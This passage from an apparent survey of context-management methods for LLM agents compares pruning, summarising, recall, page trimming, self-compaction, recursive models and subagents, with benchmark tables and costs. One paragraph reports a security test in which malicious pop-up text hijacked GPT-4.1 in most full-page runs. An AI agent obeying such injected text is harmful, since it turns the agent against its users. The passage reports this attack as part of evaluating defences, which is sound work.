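- **Staged:** the harness prunes first, with recall, and summarises only if the history is still too long.

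The staged strategy has a soft threshold at 60% of the usable window and a hard one at 85%. The other three act only at 85%. After every turn, the staged strategy works as follows:

1. Add the model's latest reasoning, action and tool result to the history.
2. If the model has asked for a saved result, copy it back into the history.
3. Mark the parts that must stay word for word: the system prompt and the task at the start, and the most recent turns at the end. The recent turns get 30% of the window and always number at least two. Everything else is the middle.
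4. Count the tokens. Below the soft threshold, leave the history as it is.
5. At or above the soft threshold, save each bulky tool result in the middle to disk and leave a placeholder with its length and number.
6. If the history is still at or above the hard threshold, have the model summarise the oldest part of the middle and merge this with any earlier summary.
7. Use the resulting history for the next request.

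With a 200,000-token window and 8,000 tokens reserved for output, the refund agent would start pruning after 23 steps and write its first summary after about 80. Without pruning, it would write its first summary after 34 steps. Delaying summaries matters because each one could omit a standing rule.

### Most of the gain comes from avoiding overflow

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the four models.

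| Benchmark and window | No management | Pruning | Pruning with recall | Summarising | Staged |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| SWE-bench, 32K | 10.0 | 44.9 | 45.7 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| SWE-bench, 64K | 34.3 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 49.3 |
| SWE-bench, 96K | 45.2 | 50.1 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 50.9 |
| SWE-bench, 128K | 48.1 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 50.0 | 50.9 |
| Terminal-Bench, 32K | 18.8 | 29.4 | 25.8 | 29.5 | 28.7 |
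| Terminal-Bench, 64K | 23.0 | 30.6 | 28.9 | 32.0 | 30.6 |
| Terminal-Bench, 96K | 24.7 | 29.5 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Terminal-Bench, 128K | 26.7 | 28.4 | 30.1 | 28.7 | 30.9 |

Without context management, 78.7% of SWE-bench runs overflowed a 32,000-token window and 8.7% overflowed a 128,000-token window. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 61.0% and 12.1%. No run overflowed under the other four strategies. Their average advantage over no management on SWE-bench shrank along with the overflow rate, from 35.7 percentage points at the smallest window to 2.7 at the largest.

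Many runs still fail even when overflow is prevented. On SWE-bench with a 32,000-token window, context management turned about 45% of the overflowed runs into successes (35.7 / 78.7), assuming it changed nothing for the runs that already fitted. On Terminal-Bench the figure is 16%.

The trajectories support this explanation. At 32,000 tokens, the median SWE-bench run without context management lasted 20 to 30 turns, and most runs ended while the agent was still looking for the faulty code. With management, the median rose to between 50 and 180 turns, depending on the model and strategy. At 128,000 tokens, runs were much the same under every strategy.

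The choice of strategy affected cost more than success. With a 32,000-token window, the largest Nemotron model solved 51.4% of SWE-bench issues at $2.57 each with pruning alone, and 58.4% at $1.25 each with summarising. Pruning alone kept the context close to the full window, so each request stayed expensive. The staged strategy had the lowest average cost of the four strategies at every window size, because early pruning often made a summary unnecessary.

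Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and a single Terminal-Bench task is worth 1.1 points, so the small differences between strategies are unreliable. Because their harness kept the original task word for word, the scores also don't show what happens to instructions a user adds later.

*Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports a gain of 12 points on long SWE-bench sessions in a tight context window, with no extra tokens. According to the paper, compaction has to start early enough, and the agent has to work long enough to need it.

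### Longer runs in larger windows

A window of 128,000 tokens is small for a leading model in late 2026. Salle and colleagues compared task scores on ProgramBench, PaperBench (reproducing research papers) and PostTrainBench (training small language models), in runs that often used several hundred thousand tokens. The harness summarised the history at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

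The compaction threshold made no measurable difference to Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, even though GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 out of 1 on PaperBench with a threshold of 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 with thresholds of 260,000 and above. Its ProgramBench scores were roughly flat, perhaps because the program files preserved most of its progress. The PostTrainBench results were too noisy to support a conclusion.

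These thresholds cover only 16% to 38% of the two larger windows, while many harnesses wait until a window is 90% to 95% full, so the result doesn't show whether waiting that long is safe.

At the 160,000-token threshold, the researchers also compared plain self-summarising with four variations. These are the PaperBench scores, with "similar" where the paper reports no clear change:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
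| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| The model summarises its own history | baseline | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Also prune old tool results | similar | similar | similar |
| Also save the full history to a file | similar | similar | 0.24 |
| Remove old reasoning before summarising | similar | 0.43 | similar |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the summary | similar | 0.43 | 0.18 |

No variation clearly beat plain self-summarising on any of the three benchmarks. Using a cheaper summariser lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 20 points but did not clearly affect Claude Opus 4.6, possibly because the summariser, Haiku, comes from the same developer as Opus. Each PaperBench figure is based on about six runs, two for each of three papers, so the larger drops deserve attention but their exact size is uncertain.

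### Why agents rarely use saved history

Neither study found a gain from saving old text for later recall, though doing so should make pruning safer. In Fan and colleagues' tests, pruning with recall beat pruning without it in 15 comparisons, lost in 14 and tied in three. Agents averaged 0.54 recalls per task at 32,000 tokens and 0.007 at 128,000. The smallest Nemotron model on Terminal-Bench used recall most, averaging 4.3 times per task, and solved 7.9% of tasks with it and 11.2% without it.

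A coding agent is often better off reopening a file or rerunning a test than using the recall tool, partly because it then gets the current version instead of an old one. The tool's description recommended this, which probably reduced the tool's use.

An agent also has to detect that something is missing. A summary that drops a user's rule leaves no placeholder like the one that marks a deleted tool result. Reloading old text also uses up some of the room that pruning freed.

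Saved history might be more useful to the refund agent, because a manager's approval may exist only in an old message. The coding benchmarks rarely test the effect of losing information like this, because the task stays fixed and the work stays on disk.

### Pruning compared with summarising

*The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that pruning did about as well as summarising on SWE-bench Verified, using the SWE-agent harness with a limit of 250 turns. Pruning kept tool results from only the last ten turns. Summarising condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten intact.

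| Model | No management | Pruning | Summarising |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

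Each cell gives the share of issues solved and the cost per issue. Pruning cut costs by more than half for four of the five configurations. Tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, which favours pruning.

The paper concludes that neither method significantly reduces the solve rate, but both drops for Gemini with reasoning are marked as significant in its results. That model had a million-token window, so most of its full histories probably fit, which makes it one of the clearest cases where trimming lowered the solve rate.

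Summarising also led to longer runs. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with pruning. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise prompt the agent to stop. Writing the summaries increased the cost by as much as 7.2%, partly because the provider could reuse little of its cached computation.

They also tried pruning throughout and summarising only after 43 turns had built up. On 50 tasks, this combination cost 7% less than pruning alone and 11% less than summarising alone. With summaries every 21 turns, the cost advantage disappeared.

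The best settings did not carry over to another harness. In OpenHands, keeping ten turns of tool results made the agent perform much worse, while keeping 58 turns worked as well as summarising. The researchers think this is because OpenHands leaves failed retries in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten recent turns may contain several error messages and little useful information.

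Pruning may also help agents that search for information. According to Salle and colleagues, the vendor Anthropic reports that clearing tool results improved performance on its internal search evaluation by 29%.

### Trimming a web page before the agent reads it

Pruning removes a tool result after the agent has used it, but a single web page can take up tens of thousands of tokens as soon as it arrives. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to trim each page before the main agent saw it. The harness numbers the lines in a text outline of the page, and the small model picks the ranges relevant to the task. The main agent sees only those lines, with a note of how many are missing.

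| Main model and trimming | WorkArena | WebArena |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-4.1, full page | 53.6% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4.1, page cut off at the bottom | 44.5% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4.1, trimmed by GPT-4.1-mini | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1, trimmed by GPT-5-mini | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, full page | 56.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trimmed by GPT-4.1-mini | 52.7% | 39.9% |

GPT-5-mini removed more than half of the page text with no clear loss of success, and total cost, including GPT-5-mini's fees, fell by 22% to 31%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell by four to five points when GPT-4.1-mini did the trimming. Most of Claude's failures occurred because the trimmed pages left out too much for it to understand them.

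On part of WebArena, the main agent solved 52.6% of tasks when the small model was told to keep lines it was unsure about, and 47.8% when it was told to remove them. With 114 tasks, this difference could be due to chance.

Trimming can remove something the agent needs. In a separate security test, pop-ups with malicious text hijacked GPT-4.1 in 90.4% of runs with full pages and in 1.0% with trimmed pages. But with trimmed pages the agent completed only 2% of its tasks, because the malicious text was part of the button that closed the pop-up, and the small model removed the button along with the text.

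### Letting the model choose when to compact

A fixed threshold can trigger a summary while the agent is halfway through a problem. In *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a compaction tool to use when they chose. Without guidance, the models often used it at unhelpful moments or not at all. It helped to give them a short set of rules for compacting when a subtask was finished, but not in the middle of a derivation or when stuck.

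Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCompact*, trained Qwen3-Coder-30B to compact its own context. While the model worked on coding tasks, GPT-5.5-Codex checked when it compacted, what it wrote in the summary and what it did next. If any of these was wrong, the harness ran a corrected version instead, and the run continued from there. The team trained the model on 1,052 such trajectories, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only runs whose final code passed the tests.

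| Method | Context | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | ---: |
| Full history | 256K window | 30.4% |
| Summary at a fixed threshold | 16K threshold | 28.8% |
| Model chooses, guided by written rules | 256K window | 31.7% |
| Model chooses, after training on corrected runs | 256K window | 32.2% |
| Model chooses, after reinforcement learning as well | 256K window | 39.6% |

No run with the 256,000-token window reached the threshold for forced compaction, so the gains in the last three rows did not come from preventing overflow. The gains before reinforcement learning are small (1.8 points is nine issues out of 500). Reinforcement learning also trained the model to write better code, so the full 9.2-point gain can't be attributed to compaction. But the trained model's pass rate fell when the team ignored its compaction calls, most clearly when the budget per task was small, so compaction did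 contribute something.

### Keeping a long input outside the window

A recursive language model keeps a long input out of the context, whereas pruning and summarising work on text that is already there. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the input as a variable in a Python session and tell the model only the input's length, its first few words and how to access it. The model writes code to read or split the text, and that code can send pieces to fresh calls of a language model. The results go into other variables, and only a short excerpt of any printed output returns to the main context. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model's output limit.

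The researchers tested GPT-5 on four tasks. In CodeQA, the model answers questions about large code collections, and in BrowseComp-Plus, it answers questions using a set of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires information from nearly every line of the input, and OOLONG-Pairs requires information from nearly every pair of entries.

| Method with GPT-5 | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
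| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Input length in tokens | 23K–4.2M | 6M–11M | 131K | 32K |
| Whole input in the prompt | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Input in the prompt, with calls to other models | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, without further calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
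| Recursive model, with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

For very long inputs, most of the benefit came from storing the text outside the context, and an ordinary coding agent with a file did just as well. Saved history was found to be of little use, but this file held the only copy of information that the agent knew it needed. The further calls mattered more on the two OOLONG tasks. The inputs for both tasks fit in GPT-5's window, so these gains did not come from preventing overflow.

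The comparison with compaction is somewhat unfair, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote GPT-5's summaries to save money. The recursive method was also sometimes more expensive, costing $0.99 per BrowseComp-Plus question against $0.57 for compaction.

More levels of recursion helped GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs but often hurt Qwen3-Coder, whose syntax errors spread through the nested calls. In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) reproduced the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of recursion improved accuracy on complex tasks, but adding a second level, or using any recursion on simple lookups, made results worse. In one case, the time taken rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

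### Subagents, notes and fewer tools

A subagent is a separate agent that runs in its own context and returns only a result to the main agent. The recursive-model results suggest that subagents help most when the main agent doesn't also have to read the whole input. GPT-5 still scored 0% on BrowseComp-Plus when it could call other models but had the input in its own prompt.

The refund queue can be split by case. If a separate subagent handled each of eight cases in five steps and returned a 500-token result, the total input would be about 1.3 million tokens instead of 4.15 million, even though every request would include the 20,000-token fixed part. The main agent's history would grow by only 500 tokens per case. The harness would have to give each subagent the standing rules and any relevant approvals, because a subagent's fresh context would contain neither.

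An agent can also keep notes outside its history. Fan and colleagues tested a task list that the harness stores separately and shows to the model before each turn, without leaving old copies in the history. With staged management and a 128,000-token window, the list raised the smallest Nemotron model's success on SWE-bench from 13.6% to 25.2%. The largest model's success fell from 67.8% to 65.8%, but its cost fell by 30%, mostly because it repeated fewer checks. The researchers did not test the list in smaller windows, where an agent would lose more of its history and might need notes more.

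Shorter tool definitions also save context, but removing tools can cause invalid calls. When the team left agents with little more than a command line, the largest Nemotron model solved slightly more SWE-bench issues at half the cost. The smallest model kept calling tools that had been removed, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. A harness that loads tool definitions only when needed could cause the same problem with a weak model.

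### When trimming helps and when it harms

Mittal found that a shortened history made success decline faster as tasks grew, which seems to contradict the gains from pruning and summarising. But Mittal compared it with a full history that still fitted, while most of the gain in Fan and colleagues' trial came from runs that would otherwise have ended in an error. A simple formula combines the two effects:

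change in success rate = o × s − (1 − o) × d

Here o is the share of runs that would overflow, s is the success rate of those runs after trimming, and d is the drop in success among runs that would have fitted anyway. Suppose s is 45% and d is 3 percentage points:

| Runs that would overflow | Change from trimming |
| ---: | ---: |
| 78.7% | +34.8 points |
| 8.7% | +1.2 points |
| 2.0% | −2.0 points |

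The values of s and d are invented, but the same method can clearly help in a small window and do harm in a large one. With these values, trimming does as much good as harm when about 6% of runs would overflow without it.

The size of d depends on what the harness removes and whether the agent can recover it. Mittal's shortened histories left out the model's own earlier work, which pruning keeps. An agent can recover information from files on disk more easily than a number that appeared only in the conversation. For some models d may be negative, since the Qwen model in Zhang and colleagues' tests did slightly better when it cleared old material early.

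An operator should count how often the agent exceeds its context window before choosing a remedy, then compare its performance with trimmed and full histories on runs where the full history fits. Task scores alone are not enough for this comparison, because an agent can finish a task even after trimming has removed a rule it was supposed to follow throughout.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it can lose | Evidence | Cost |
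| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prune old tool results | Overflow, until the remaining text fills the window | Results that the agent cannot look up again | +35 points on SWE-bench at 32K (Fan and colleagues); about half the cost for most models (Lindenbauer and colleagues) | No extra model call, but some repeated lookups |
| Summarise the history | Overflow, even in very long runs | Standing rules, later instructions, details | +36 points at 32K (Fan and colleagues); −9 points for one model with a large window (Lindenbauer and colleagues) | Up to 7% of the total bill |
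| Prune first, then summarise | Overflow, with fewer summaries | The same as summarising, but usually later | Similar success at the lowest average cost (Fan and colleagues) | Thresholds need tuning for each harness |
| Save old history for recall | Permanent loss of old text | Free context, when the agent reloads text | No overall gain (Fan and colleagues, Salle and colleagues) | Storage and an extra tool |
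| Trim pages on arrival | A single page filling the window | Buttons or facts that the agent needs | From +3 to −5 points with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Kerboua and colleagues) | A small-model call per step; total cost still fell |
| Let the model choose when to compact | Summaries in the middle of unfinished work | Whatever the summary omits | +1.3 points with written rules, +9.2 after training that also covered coding (Zhang and colleagues) | Written rules or training |
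| Keep long inputs outside the window | Overflow from the input itself | Connections between pieces, if the model splits the text badly | 0% to 91% on BrowseComp-Plus (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab) | Varies widely; slow on simple tasks |
| Use subagents | Growth of the main agent's history | Rules and facts that the harness does not pass on | 36% to 56% on OOLONG from added model calls (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab) | The fixed part again in every subagent |
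| Keep a task list outside the history | Loss of track of the plan | Little, if the list stays up to date | +12 points for a weak model, 30% lower cost for a strong one (Fan and colleagues) | A few tokens per turn |
| Store rules and re-insert them | Loss of standing rules in summaries | Rules that the harness does not recognise | Violations fell from 30% to 0% in Chen's tests | About 47 tokens per compaction |
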